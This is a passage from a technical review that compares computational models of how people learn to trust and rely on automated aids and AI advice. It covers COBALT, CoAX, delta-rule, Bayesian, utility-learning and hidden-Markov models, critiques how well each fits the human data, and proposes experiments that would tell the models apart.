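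The ratings are also imprecise because they come from only sixteen people. The standard error of the human average is 0.03 to 0.04, so the ratings with two cues differ clearly from 0.70, but the single-cue ratings of 0.75 and 0.74 do not. People rated the aid about 0.06 higher with two cues than with one, whereas the model's estimate rose by only 0.02.

### When people and the model refuse the aid

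Blaha and colleagues compared the model with people on choices as well as ratings. They report that the model came close to people's average PPP with all four displays, and to their negative predictive power (NPP), the share of refusals in which the aid would have failed, when both cues were on the screen. With a single cue, the model's NPP was too low, and more than half of its refusals came on trials where the aid would have been right. People's NPP was about as high as their PPP and was highest with the Number display.

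Lebiere and colleagues write that the model's NPP was 0.48 for "Age and Text" and, in the same sentence, 0.81 for Text and Graphic. The first pair must be Age and Number, for which they later give 0.47 and 0.49. An NPP of 0.48 for Text would also mean that the aid was right on 77% of all Text trials instead of 70%, because the model chose the aid on 82% of them with a PPP of 0.82.

With the correct labels, these averages translate into approximate counts for the 143 trials with each display:

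| Display | Chose aid, aid right | Chose aid, aid wrong | Refused aid, aid right | Refused aid, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Number | 76 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Text or Graphic | 96 | 21 | 5 | 21 |

The second cue raised the model's NPP from 0.48 to 0.81 by reducing needless refusals of the aid from more than 20 to about 5. It did not help the model to spot failures, since with every display the model chose the aid on about half of the roughly 43 trials where the aid was going to fail, even when the cues identified those trials with certainty. The same probably holds for the participants, because the model matched both of their scores with two cues, and those scores and the 70% reliability together largely determine the counts.

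Blaha and colleagues suggest that the mismatch with a single cue arose because people carried knowledge from one display to the next. Working with both cues first may help people make better use of one, whereas the simulated participants started afresh with each display. In later simulations by Lebiere and colleagues, the model's NPP with one cue rose when it retained memories of a two-cue display, but this shows only that the explanation is possible. It could be tested with the participants' own data, because they saw the displays in random order. About half of them should have begun with a single cue, and if the explanation is right, their NPP on that first display should be as low as the model's.

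People may also have worked out a rule. A person with the Age display who refuses the aid only when the data are over 24 hours old has an NPP of 100%, because the aid always fails on such data. The model has no rules and only averages over similar trials. If the aid fails on 15-hour-old data because of a sensor count that the display does not show, that failure also counts against the aid the next time the data are 14 hours old. Some people may have dismissed such failures as bad luck.

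The decision to follow or ignore the arrow after choosing the aid adds little to the comparison. When people ignored the aid's arrow, it was wrong only about a quarter of the time, not much better than if they had ignored arrows at random. The model's rate was similar, at 28 to 30%. But the model's averages for this stage are hard to reconcile with those for the first. The arrows it chose were right 77 to 82% of the time, yet those it followed were right only 60 to 72% of the time and those it ignored 70 to 72%. Every chosen arrow was either followed or ignored, so the rate for all chosen arrows should lie between the other two. Averaging over runs in which the model ignored very few arrows might produce this gap. Until the gap is explained, these figures are weak evidence for the model.

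### How demanding the comparison was

Some instance-based models of trust have never been compared with people. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) notes that one such model, for dispatchers of fully automated metro trains, lacked validation. The COBALT model came close to several human averages even though its settings were not tuned to the participants, which counts in its favour.

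PPP was easy to match, however. Choosing at random in this task scores 0.70, so the model's 0.77 to 0.82 is only modestly better than chance. The model had more room for error on NPP, and it was wrong for two of the four displays.

Blaha and colleagues also developed and assessed the model on the same data. They left the settings at their defaults, but they chose the features and starting instances and made search time the goal. The five-outcome example showed that such choices can matter as much as the settings. A stricter test would fix the whole model before collecting data from new participants, preferably in a different task.

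The comparison also provides little evidence about individuals or learning. It averages over all 143 trials with a display, so a person who learned the cues in the first 20 trials could have the same average as one who improved slowly throughout. It does not test whether the model can predict anyone's next choice. Human ratings varied about twice as much as the model's with three of the four displays, as one would expect when every simulated participant has the same settings and starting memories. The comparison with 16 people's averages also does not answer two questions from the discussion page for the talk in which Blaha and colleagues presented the model. Marieke Van Vugt asked whether the model could explain why some people rely on automation more than others, and Junya Morita asked what advantage it had over other learning methods, such as reinforcement learning.

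### CoAX: finding out how people reason before modelling them

If people differ in their strategies, a modeller can try to identify those strategies before building a model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did this in *CoAX* for people who read explanations of an AI's output. Participants saw the attributes of a case, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine, and predicted which of two labels the AI would give it. They did not decide whether to rely on the AI, but the study is still relevant to models of reliance because it tests a similar account of memory on many more people, fits it to each person and compares it with competing models.

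One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw importance scores, which show how much each attribute mattered to the AI's answer in that case. A third group saw attribution scores, which also show which of the two labels each attribute favoured.

In a first study, 20 students thought aloud while they worked. From the transcripts, Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies and turned each into a version of the model:

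| Strategy | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Compares cases on a few attributes that seem to matter in general, and ignores any explanation |
| Salient features | Compares cases on the attributes that the explanation marks as important this time |
| Attribution sum | Adds up the scores for each label, recalling from past cases which label an attribute favours if the explanation does not show it |
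| Importance patterns | Compares cases on their importance scores alone, and ignores the attributes' values |

The last of these is a mistake, because an attribute's importance depends on its value. A fifth version guesses at random. When the strategies draw on memory, recent cases count for more than old ones, as in the COBALT model. But CoAX also drops a case once its activation falls below a threshold, which COBALT does not do.

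The main study had 335 online participants, not counting 165 people who failed questions about the display. Each participant worked with one of three datasets, on wine quality, forest cover or personal income, and saw one type of explanation or none. In each of two sessions, they learned from 10 cases with feedback and then predicted the AI's label in 36 test rounds without feedback. The modellers fitted each candidate strategy to a block of 18 test answers and kept the one that best described those answers.

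When the screen showed attribution scores, the fitted strategy was always the attribution sum, except for participants who seemed to be guessing. When it showed importance scores, the fitted strategies varied. The attribution sum fitted 37 to 39% of sessions, sensitive features 22 to 35%, salient features 18 to 37%, and importance patterns 3 to 7%. People looking at the same display thus appear to have stored and compared different things. This suggests a need to check the COBALT model's assumption that every participant has the same kind of instance. For example, some people with the Text display may have attended only to the age of the data.

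Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the accuracy of real and simulated participants. A correlation can be high even if one set of scores is always lower than the other. With the income data, people predicted the AI's label correctly 85.8% of the time with attribution scores and 68.4% of the time with no explanation, compared with 78.9% and 60.5% for the simulated participants. CoAX put that dataset's five conditions in the same order as people's results, but was 3 to 8 points less accurate than people in each.

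The study tested how well CoAX described individual answers by comparing it with three ordinary machine-learning methods: a decision tree, nearest-neighbour classification and a small neural network. The first measure in the table, negative log-likelihood, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. A coin toss scores 0.69. The second measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, and lower is again better.

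| Explanation | CoAX, log-likelihood measure | Best rival | CoAX, BIC | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits people clearly better than its rivals on the first measure. Its score of 0.47 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 63%, compared with 56% for the best rival. After the penalty for parameters, its lead is small in the first two rows, and in the third both the neural network and nearest-neighbour classification do better. But the published table marks CoAX's 25.7 as the best value in that row, so either the number or the marking is wrong. Only the first measure reliably supports the general claim that CoAX fits people better than its rivals.

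Even there, the comparison measures only how well each model describes answers that the researchers had already used to fit it. For people who saw importance scores, the researchers could choose among five CoAX strategies and adjust up to three parameters to fit each person's 18 two-option answers. The usual BIC penalty accounts for the parameters but not for choosing the strategy afterwards. The rival models had some flexibility too, since the researchers also tuned them to each person's answers. The comparison doesn't show how well any of the models would predict a person's next 18 answers.

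CoAX falls short of a model of reliance in two further ways. Its participants received no feedback during the test rounds, so the study does not show how a success or a failure changes the next decision. They also never had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose simulating the person's own answer to the underlying question, comparing it with the AI's advice and then computing the switching rates of Schemmer and colleagues. They say that this extension still needs testing with people. They also ran a set of experiments only on simulated participants, in which, for instance, showing more attributes made the AI harder to predict without an explanation. They present these results as hypotheses that later studies still need to test with people.

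## Other learning models and where their predictions differ

Junya Morita asked what advantage the COBALT model had over other ways of modelling learning. The answer matters because a good fit to people's behaviour supports activation and blending only if rival rules fit worse. Researchers have used four main alternatives to model how people learn about an aid. The delta rule keeps one running estimate, and Bayesian counting keeps a tally of successes and failures. ACT-R's utility learning attaches a value to each action, while a hidden Markov model represents the person as moving between a few unseen states of trust.

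### The delta rule

The delta rule stores no individual experiences, only an estimate $r$ of the aid's reliability, which changes after each outcome:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(o_t - r_{t-1})$$

The outcome $o_t$ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves in response to it. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0.5, four successes raise the estimate to 0.60, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80, and a failure on the fifth trial lowers it to 0.64. If the failure comes first, the estimate drops to 0.40 and the four successes then raise it to 0.75.

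Recent outcomes therefore count for more, as they do in instance-based learning. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.20, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.13. After five trials, the starting estimate still has a weight of 0.33, which is why both results are below the observed rate of 0.80.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, applied the rule to an AI that reports its own confidence, where people have to learn what that confidence is worth. Their 200 online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour the AI judged more numerous, and how confident it was, and said whether it was correct or wrong. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. They received feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time for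 everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns:

| Pattern | When the AI was more likely right than wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

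In their model, the person converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a personal estimate $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to confidence. A positive $w$ means that the person takes high confidence as a good sign, and a negative $w$ means the opposite. After each trial, a form of the delta rule updates both:

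$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,(o_t - v_t) \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,(o_t - v_t)\ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Each learning rate has one value for trials when the AI was right and another for trials when it was wrong. With the two starting values, that makes six parameters per person.

Li and Steyvers estimate that people began, on average, with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. A person with these values expects the AI to be right 89% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If the AI then makes an error at 90% confidence, the person's estimate for the next 90% report falls to 82%, using the learning rates fitted to the overconfident condition (0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity). The error also makes the person doubt the AI when it is less confident, and the estimate for a 50% report falls from 65% to 55%. Measured in log-odds, the change in baseline trust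 accounts for about two-thirds of the fall for 90% reports and all of the fall for 50% reports.

The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But Li and Steyvers tested no rival learning rule, and they estimated the model's parameters from the same choices they tested it on. A 75% match is also not especially high. In the last ten trials of the three conditions without reversal, predicting that everyone would answer correctly would have matched 86 to 88% of choices.

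Many people failed to learn when the AI's confidence was reversed. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%. By this criterion, 44% of the reversed group were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. By the end, learners in the reversed group had an average sensitivity of −2.15 and non-learners 0.01. The non-learners had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without starting to treat it as a bad one. When the AI was wrong, the fitted learning rate for sensitivity was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. These rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it, because Li and Steyvers used the same participant choices to classify people and to fit the rates.

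The equation also requires a person's estimate to either rise or fall steadily with the AI's confidence. A person who followed it could not learn that an AI is dependable when it reports 20% or 80% confidence but often wrong when it reports 50%. An instance-based model could learn this pattern from similar past cases. If people learned it too, this version of the delta rule would be wrong.

### Counting successes and failures

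In Bayesian counting, the person assumes that the aid has one fixed but unknown reliability, and every outcome is equally good evidence about it. If the person starts by regarding all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected reliability after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is

$$\frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

Four successes and one failure give an estimate of 5/7, or 0.71, whatever their order. The same rule is equivalent to a delta rule whose learning rate falls from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/7 for the fifth and 1/102 for the hundredth. A person who learned this way would adjust their estimate less in response to the same prediction error as they gained experience.

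Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let a failure count for more than a success. Their formula for trust is

$$\frac{\alpha_0 + w^s s}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + w^s s + w^f f}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent the person's initial attitude, and $w^s$ and $w^f$ are the weights of a success and a failure. For most people, the fitted weight of a failure was the larger. With weights of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78. Such a person would underestimate the aid permanently, however much experience they had.

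Guo and Yang tested the rule on existing data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones reported threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict each person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's own first 10 ratings, and then one rating every 10 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

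That comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Xu and Dudek designed OPTIMo to infer a supervisor's trust in a robot partly from when the supervisor steps in to correct it. Guo and Yang removed this information so that all three models would use only the drones' performance. They also did not test a simple baseline that predicts trust will stay at the level the person last reported.

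The rule did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed with the drones' performance and then settled; "oscillators", whose trust kept fluctuating; and "disbelievers", whose trust was always low. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, other researchers nevertheless used the rule to estimate trust between questionnaire answers. They treated the resulting curve as the measure of trust to be predicted from eye movements, so any error in the rule becomes an error in that measure.

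### Two learning speeds

Bayesian counting did much worse in a broader comparison. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) fitted eight models to data from 240 students in three earlier experiments. The students classified ships on a map, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. After each of 120 or 160 classifications, they estimated the probability that the automation's next answer would be correct. The automation's reliability stayed at 75% for one of the eight groups and changed without warning for the others, in some cases switching between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions.

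The best model overall was a "two-kernel" delta rule, which runs a slow and a fast delta rule side by side. In this model, a person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. When the comparison allowed for the number of parameters, this model came first in seven of the eight groups and second in the other, where the result depended on one unusual participant.

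The average fitted values for one group show how the rule can produce long stability and then a sudden loss of confidence. The starting estimate is 0.78, the slow rate 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. After four successes and a failure, the slow estimate is 0.78 and the fast one 0.62. The gap is below the threshold, so the person still goes by the slow estimate. After a second failure, the estimates are 0.76 and 0.41, the gap exceeds the threshold, and the person's stated expectation drops from 0.78 to 0.41. The fitted values are averages over people, so they may not describe any one person.

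Strickland and colleagues found that a single delta rule with a learning rate low enough to follow the long-run trend underestimated people's reaction to the latest outcome, while a higher rate fit the trend poorly. That reaction was slightly counterproductive because each short block had a fixed number of errors, so an error made another one less likely on the next ship.

No model described everyone. For 83% of participants, one model was clearly better than the rest. Among these people, the two-kernel rule was best for 17 to 48%, depending on the group, and a model with no learning was best for 4 to 47%. Bayesian counting was best for no more than 9% in any group.

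Counting was best for just 4% of people even in the group whose automation stayed at 75% reliability. Changes in reliability, which Guo and Yang's drones did not have, therefore do not fully explain why counting failed here. The question people were asked may have mattered more, because asking about the automation's *next* answer probably directs attention to its last one more than asking about trust does. Guo and Yang also gave failures extra weight and did not test a rule with two speeds.

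None of the eight models was an instance-based model with activation and blending, so the result is not direct evidence against the COBALT account. The most similar model bases its whole estimate on a single past experience drawn from memory, usually a recent one. Blending averages over all stored experiences and might fit these data better than a single delta rule. At a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the latest of 100 outcomes has about 5% of the total weight, and the latest 29 share half of it. A delta rule that gives the latest outcome the same 5% puts half the weight on the last 12 or 13. Instance-based memory can therefore respond quickly to new outcomes while still giving weight to much older ones, which is roughly what the two-kernel rule uses two learning rates to do. The data and code are public, so researchers could test this directly.

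Strickland and colleagues modelled what people expected of the automation, but not their decision to accept its advice. They suggest combining their learning rules with a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until there is enough to choose one. Evidence for agreeing with the automation would build up faster when people had learned that it was more reliable. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains how to program such a decision model.

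### Learning what an action is worth

ACT-R has a second way of learning, which does not involve remembered cases. It represents skills as rules of the form "in this situation, do that", and each rule has a utility, a number for how well it has paid off. When several rules apply, the one with the highest utility usually wins. A reward $R$ then changes the utility $U$ of the rules that led to it:

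$$U_i(n) = U_i(n-1) + \alpha\,[R_i(n) - U_i(n-1)]$$

This is the delta rule again, applied to an action instead of a belief about the aid. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, the five outcomes give the same 0.64 and 0.75 at a learning rate of 0.2, ACT-R's default. But the reward can also include time or effort, so a person may learn to avoid a reliable aid that is slow to use.

Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, chose utility learning because they considered retrieval from memory too slow for continuous control. They modelled a 40-second task in which people kept a moving vehicle on a winding line, switching as often as they liked between the arrow keys and an automatic controller. Between 30% and 70% of commands reached the vehicle, and this rate varied separately for manual and automatic control, which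 made 25 combinations. The 63 participants used the automation more when it was more capable and when manual control was less capable.

The standard version of utility learning reproduced this poorly, for two reasons. First, the simulated person's key presses took time, so manual control received fewer rewards per second than automatic control. Morita and colleagues corrected this by making each reward depend on the distance travelled since the last one. Second, the standard version decided whether to switch without directly comparing the two kinds of control, so they added a gate that allows a switch only when the other kind has at least as high a value as the current one. They interpret these two values as trust in the automation and confidence in one's own control.

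| Reward | Gate | Share of time on automation, R² | Typical error in that share | Typical error in number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.46 | 0.21 | 14.8 |
| By distance | No | 0.79 | 0.14 | 15.6 |
| Standard | Yes | 0.62 | 0.15 | 11.1 |
| By distance | Yes | 0.95 | 0.07 | 6.0 |

R² measures how closely the simulated averages follow the human ones across the 25 combinations, with 1 as a perfect match. The full model clearly fits best, although it still switches more often than people do. It was also helped by information about markers at each corner of the line, which participants could not see. Because the study compares averages, it cannot establish whether any individual learned this way.

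In the gate, the value of each kind of control changes only while that kind is in use. The gate therefore makes the distinctive prediction that someone who gives up on the automation will go back to it only if manual control disappoints them, however long ago the automation failed.

### Moving between hidden states of trust

In the models so far, a person's expectation changes gradually, although the two-kernel rule can also make it jump. In a hidden Markov model, the person is always in one of a few states, such as low or high trust, which nobody can observe directly. The person's probability of relying on the aid depends on the state, and after each trial the person may stay in the same state or move to another.

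Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built such a model with three states. It has three parts:

$$P(z_1 \mid x_1, b) \qquad P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_t, e_{t-1}) \qquad P(d_t \mid z_t, x_t, e_{t-1})$$

The first gives the probability of starting in each state $z$, given the task $x_1$ and the person's background $b$. The second gives the probability of moving from one state to another, given the current task and the previous experience $e_{t-1}$ (whether the person accepted the AI's advice and whether that advice was right). The third gives the probability of the decision $d_t$ to accept or reject the advice. Li and colleagues estimated all three from people's choices instead of fixing in advance how much a success or a failure should matter.

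Their 245 online participants saw seven facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI advised them and was right in 15 of the 20 cases. They learned the correct answer each time. Participants gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for an error, depending on their group.

Li and colleagues trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than a cost-benefit model, an explicit equation for trust and three machine-learning methods. The trust equation sometimes followed the group's average reliance as well as the hidden Markov model did, but it was significantly worse at predicting individuals.

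This result does not establish that trust changes in jumps, because the hidden Markov model infers a new person's present state from their earlier choices, whereas the cost-benefit model uses only the AI's past accuracy. Someone who has rejected the advice ten times will probably reject it again, even if they have learned nothing, and the hidden Markov model can use those rejections to predict the next choice.

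One of its estimates is also hard to reconcile with the other models, in which a success never lowers the expectation. Among people in the low-trust state who accepted advice, those whose advice proved right were 23 percentage points *less* likely to move to medium trust than those whose advice proved wrong. The states may partly reflect something besides trust, since Li and colleagues labelled them only by how often people in each one accepted advice.

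A simple two-state model shows why group averages cannot reveal whether individual trust changes gradually or in jumps. Suppose each success moves a person from low to high trust with probability 0.2, and each failure moves a person from high to low with the same probability. If half of a large group starts in each state, the share with high trust after the five outcomes will be 0.64 if the failure comes last and 0.75 if it comes first. The delta rule gives exactly the same figures, although each person's trust here is always either high or low.

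The two accounts make different predictions once an observer sees someone choose. Suppose the first five trials were compulsory, and that people use the aid 90% of the time when trust is high and 20% of the time when it is low. On trial six, after a late failure, the chance that a person uses the aid is 65%. If this person refuses it and learns nothing new, the chance of use on trial seven drops to 33%, because the refusal suggests that trust was low. The delta rule predicts the same chance of use on trial seven as on trial six, because the refusal changes nothing under that rule. A good test would have to allow for a habit of repeating one's last choice and for lasting differences between people, since either could produce the same drop.

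Later work has kept the idea of a hidden state and explored how a machine could use it. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a robot that can either act alone or ask its human supervisor for help. The paper models the supervisor's trust as either high or low, changing with the supervisor's experience and the difficulty of the task. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an AI assistant that adapted its behaviour to the user's trust reduced over-reliance when trust was high and under-reliance when it was low. However, the assistant was given the user's trust level. It was difficult to identify when trust was high or low using simple rules based on the interaction history.

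### The same five outcomes under each rule

The table shows the expected reliability after the five outcomes and after 20 more trials in which the person neither uses the aid nor hears about it. In the instance-based rows, the model uses a decay of 0.5, stores repeated outcomes together and has no noise.

| Model | Failure last | Failure first | Failure last, 20 trials later | Failure first, 20 trials later |
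|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based, temperature 0.354 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Instance-based, temperature 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Delta rule or utility learning, rate 0.2, start 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Two-kernel delta rule, average values above | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Bayesian counting, all values equally likely at first | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The levels in the first two columns are a weak test because they depend on the settings. A delta rule that started at 0.9 instead of 0.5 would give 0.77 when the failure comes last. The change over the next 20 trials is more informative. The predictions in the last three rows stay fixed because those models change only when there is a new outcome. A hidden Markov model's prediction could stay fixed or change, depending on whether the modeller lets people change state without a new outcome.

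Instance-based expectations change because memories fade at different speeds. An experience that is one trial old loses 29% of its contribution to activation over the next trial, while one that is 21 trials old loses only about 2%. Right after trial five, the late failure is the freshest memory, so it fades fastest. Over 20 trials, its contribution falls by 78%, while the combined contribution of the four successes falls by 63%. The successes' advantage therefore grows from 2.2:1 to 3.8:1, and the low temperature magnifies these ratios to about 10:1 and 43:1. With more time, only the count of four successes to one failure matters, so both orders end at the same value.

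The prediction depends on ACT-R's assumption that old memories fade more slowly than new ones. If every memory instead lost 20% of its strength per trial, forgetting would not change the ratio of the strength of remembered successes to that of remembered failures.

Another rule, called "decay", predicts the opposite for an unused aid, because it shrinks the value of an unchosen option towards zero on every trial. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) compared this rule with an instance-based model and a delta rule. If successes are worth 1 and failures 0, a person following the decay rule would lose interest in an unused aid, whereas one following the instance-based rule would forgive its late failure.

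Konstantinidis and colleagues had 525 people choose 100 times between a button that always gave 250 points and a risky one that gave either 500 or nothing. For some people, the chance of winning 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%. The risky button became the better choice after trial 50, but these people chose it more than half the time only after trial 75. This delay occurred even when they saw what the other button would have given, so a lack of information was not the only cause. All three models followed the average choices closely, which again suggests that averages over a whole task do little to distinguish learning rules.

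### An experiment that would separate the models

A direct test would need four groups of people, all required to use an aid for five trials. Two groups would see the failure first and two would see it last. One group from each pair would estimate the aid's reliability immediately. The other two would estimate it after 20 more trials of the same task, without the aid or any information about its performance.

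Each kind of model makes a prediction that holds whatever its exact settings. Bayesian counting predicts that the order never matters. The single delta rule and utility learning predict that it matters equally before and after the gap. Instance-based learning predicts that it matters before the gap but matters little afterward, provided that time spent without the aid counts as time in memory. Separate groups are needed before and after the gap because someone who has already given an estimate may simply remember it.

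If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15, similar to that of the ratings in COBALT, an experiment with about 30 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the instance-based pattern at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.354, all the estimates are close to the top of the scale, and the experiment would need about 105 people per group for the same chance.

People might also drift back during the gap to whatever they believed before they started, which would shrink the effect of order too. The experimenter could distinguish this from instance-based learning by leading everyone to expect an aid that is right about half the time. Drifting back would then lower both estimates, while under instance-based learning at a temperature of 1, the estimate after a late failure should rise from 0.69 towards 0.80.

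People's choices could provide a second test. Suppose that, after a late failure, people can either use the aid or call on a slower alternative that never errs, like COBALT's Commander. If the alternative performs the same every time, people have no new reason to go back to the aid under utility learning, but they do under instance-based learning, because the memory of the failure fades. People may also return out of curiosity, so the experimenter would need to compare them with a group that saw the failure at the start and whose memory of it has already faded more.

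The two-kernel rule needs a different test, since order makes hardly any difference to it at the average fitted values. A long run of successes followed by two failures would expose it:

| Model | After 50 successes and one failure | After a second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-based, temperature 0.354 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Instance-based, temperature 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Delta rule, rate 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
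| Two-kernel delta rule | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bayesian counting | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The predictions of the two-kernel rule and the instance-based model at a temperature of 1 agree after the first failure but differ by 45 points after the second.

The existing reliance data cannot replace the experiment with a gap, because participants in the studies by Li and Steyvers, Strickland and colleagues, and Li and colleagues found out on every trial whether the AI had been right, even when they had rejected its advice. The choice data from Konstantinidis and colleagues are more promising, because some participants saw only the result of the button they pressed. Researchers could check whether those who stopped pressing the risky button after a loss grew more likely to try it again as the loss became less recent.

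## Fitting a model to one person and checking it against simpler predictors

A model can match a group's average reliance and still fail to predict what one member will do next, particularly an unusual member such as a non-learner in Li and Steyvers's reversed condition. To predict one person's choices, a modeller has to estimate that person's decay, noise and starting beliefs from their earlier choices. The modeller then checks the predictions against choices not used in the estimates.

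### From a person's record to a prediction

The modeller first feeds the model the person's actual history, with every case, choice and outcome in order. At trial 40, the model's memory then holds what this person experienced in the first 39 trials, not what a simulated person might have experienced. For any settings $\theta$, the model gives a probability for each choice $c_t$ that the person made, given the history $h_t$ up to that point. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the settings:

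$$L(\theta) = \prod_t P(c_t \mid h_t, \theta)$$

The modeller keeps the settings with the highest likelihood. In the five-outcome example with a late failure, the model gave a 70% chance of using the aid on trial six at a temperature of 0.354 and a 17% chance at a temperature of 1. If the person uses the aid on that trial, the likelihood of the lower temperature is about four times that of the higher one. Later choices can raise or lower this ratio.

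ACT-R modellers have mostly not used likelihood to evaluate their models. In *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked at 15 ACT-R journal papers from the previous two years and found none that did. The usual measures are correlation and mean squared error, which measure how closely a model's output matches the data. Stocco and colleagues prefer likelihood because it applies as easily to one person as to a group and can combine different kinds of data, such as choices and response times. They also warn that squared error gives too much weight to the most variable observations, which can distort the estimates when a model's equations are non-linear, as ACT-R's are.

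Likelihood has a weakness too, because one surprising choice can change it a lot. If the model gave a choice a probability of 1 in 1,000, that choice lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, about as much as ten choices that the model gave a probability of 50%. A single accidental response can therefore shift the parameter estimates substantially. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, propose replacing the log-likelihood with measures that are less sensitive to outliers. A simpler precaution is to assume that people choose at random on a small share of trials.

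No formula turns a person's choices directly into the best settings for an ACT-R model, so the modeller has to search for them. In simple cases, the probability of each choice at least has an exact formula. Suppose the aid has one instance for success and one for failure, the person is right 80% of the time alone, and the temperature is the noise parameter $\sigma$ times the square root of 2. The probability of using the aid is then

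$$P(\text{use}) = \frac{e^{z}(e^{z}-1-z)}{(e^{z}-1)^2} \qquad z = \frac{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}}{\sigma} - \sqrt{2}\,\ln 4$$

where the activations leave out the noise. For the late failure, $z$ is 1.25 and the probability is 70%, as before.

With more instances, the modeller usually has to run the model many times and count how often it makes each choice. Trying 20 values each of decay, noise and starting belief gives 8,000 combinations. At 1,000 runs per combination, fitting one person's record of 100 choices requires 800 million simulated decisions. Better search methods try far fewer combinations, but speed still matters for updating the estimates while the person is working.

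*Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (2022) translates ACT-R's memory into a linear ballistic accumulator, a mathematical model in which evidence for several responses builds up in a race. Researchers can already fit such models efficiently, so they can estimate a person's ACT-R parameters without building a full ACT-R model. The method recovered known parameters from simulated data, but it describes memories competing, so it would need adapting for a model that blends them. A more direct attempt may be *Algorithmic metacognition through fast inverse instance-based learning*, by Stocco, Bushnell and Poovendran, which Poovendran and colleagues list as in press for a 2026 conference on cognitive modelling.

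### Why a good fit can have the wrong settings

Settings that fit a person's choices well may still be wrong, because different settings can predict the same choices. The formula above shows how this happens. The difference in activation is divided by the noise, so a change in decay that widens the difference can be cancelled by more noise. All three pairs of settings in this table lie within the ranges that PyIBL's manual calls typical:

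| Decay | Noise | Chance of use, failure last | Chance of use, failure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 70% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 70% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 70% | 98% |

Choices made just after a late failure cannot distinguish these settings, however many the modeller collects. Choices made after an early failure can, but if the third pair is the true one, it takes nearly 40 of them, on average, before the data favour it over the second by 20 to 1. The timing of failures in a person's history therefore matters as much as the history's length, and a record in which failures always come at similar points may not be enough to determine decay and noise.

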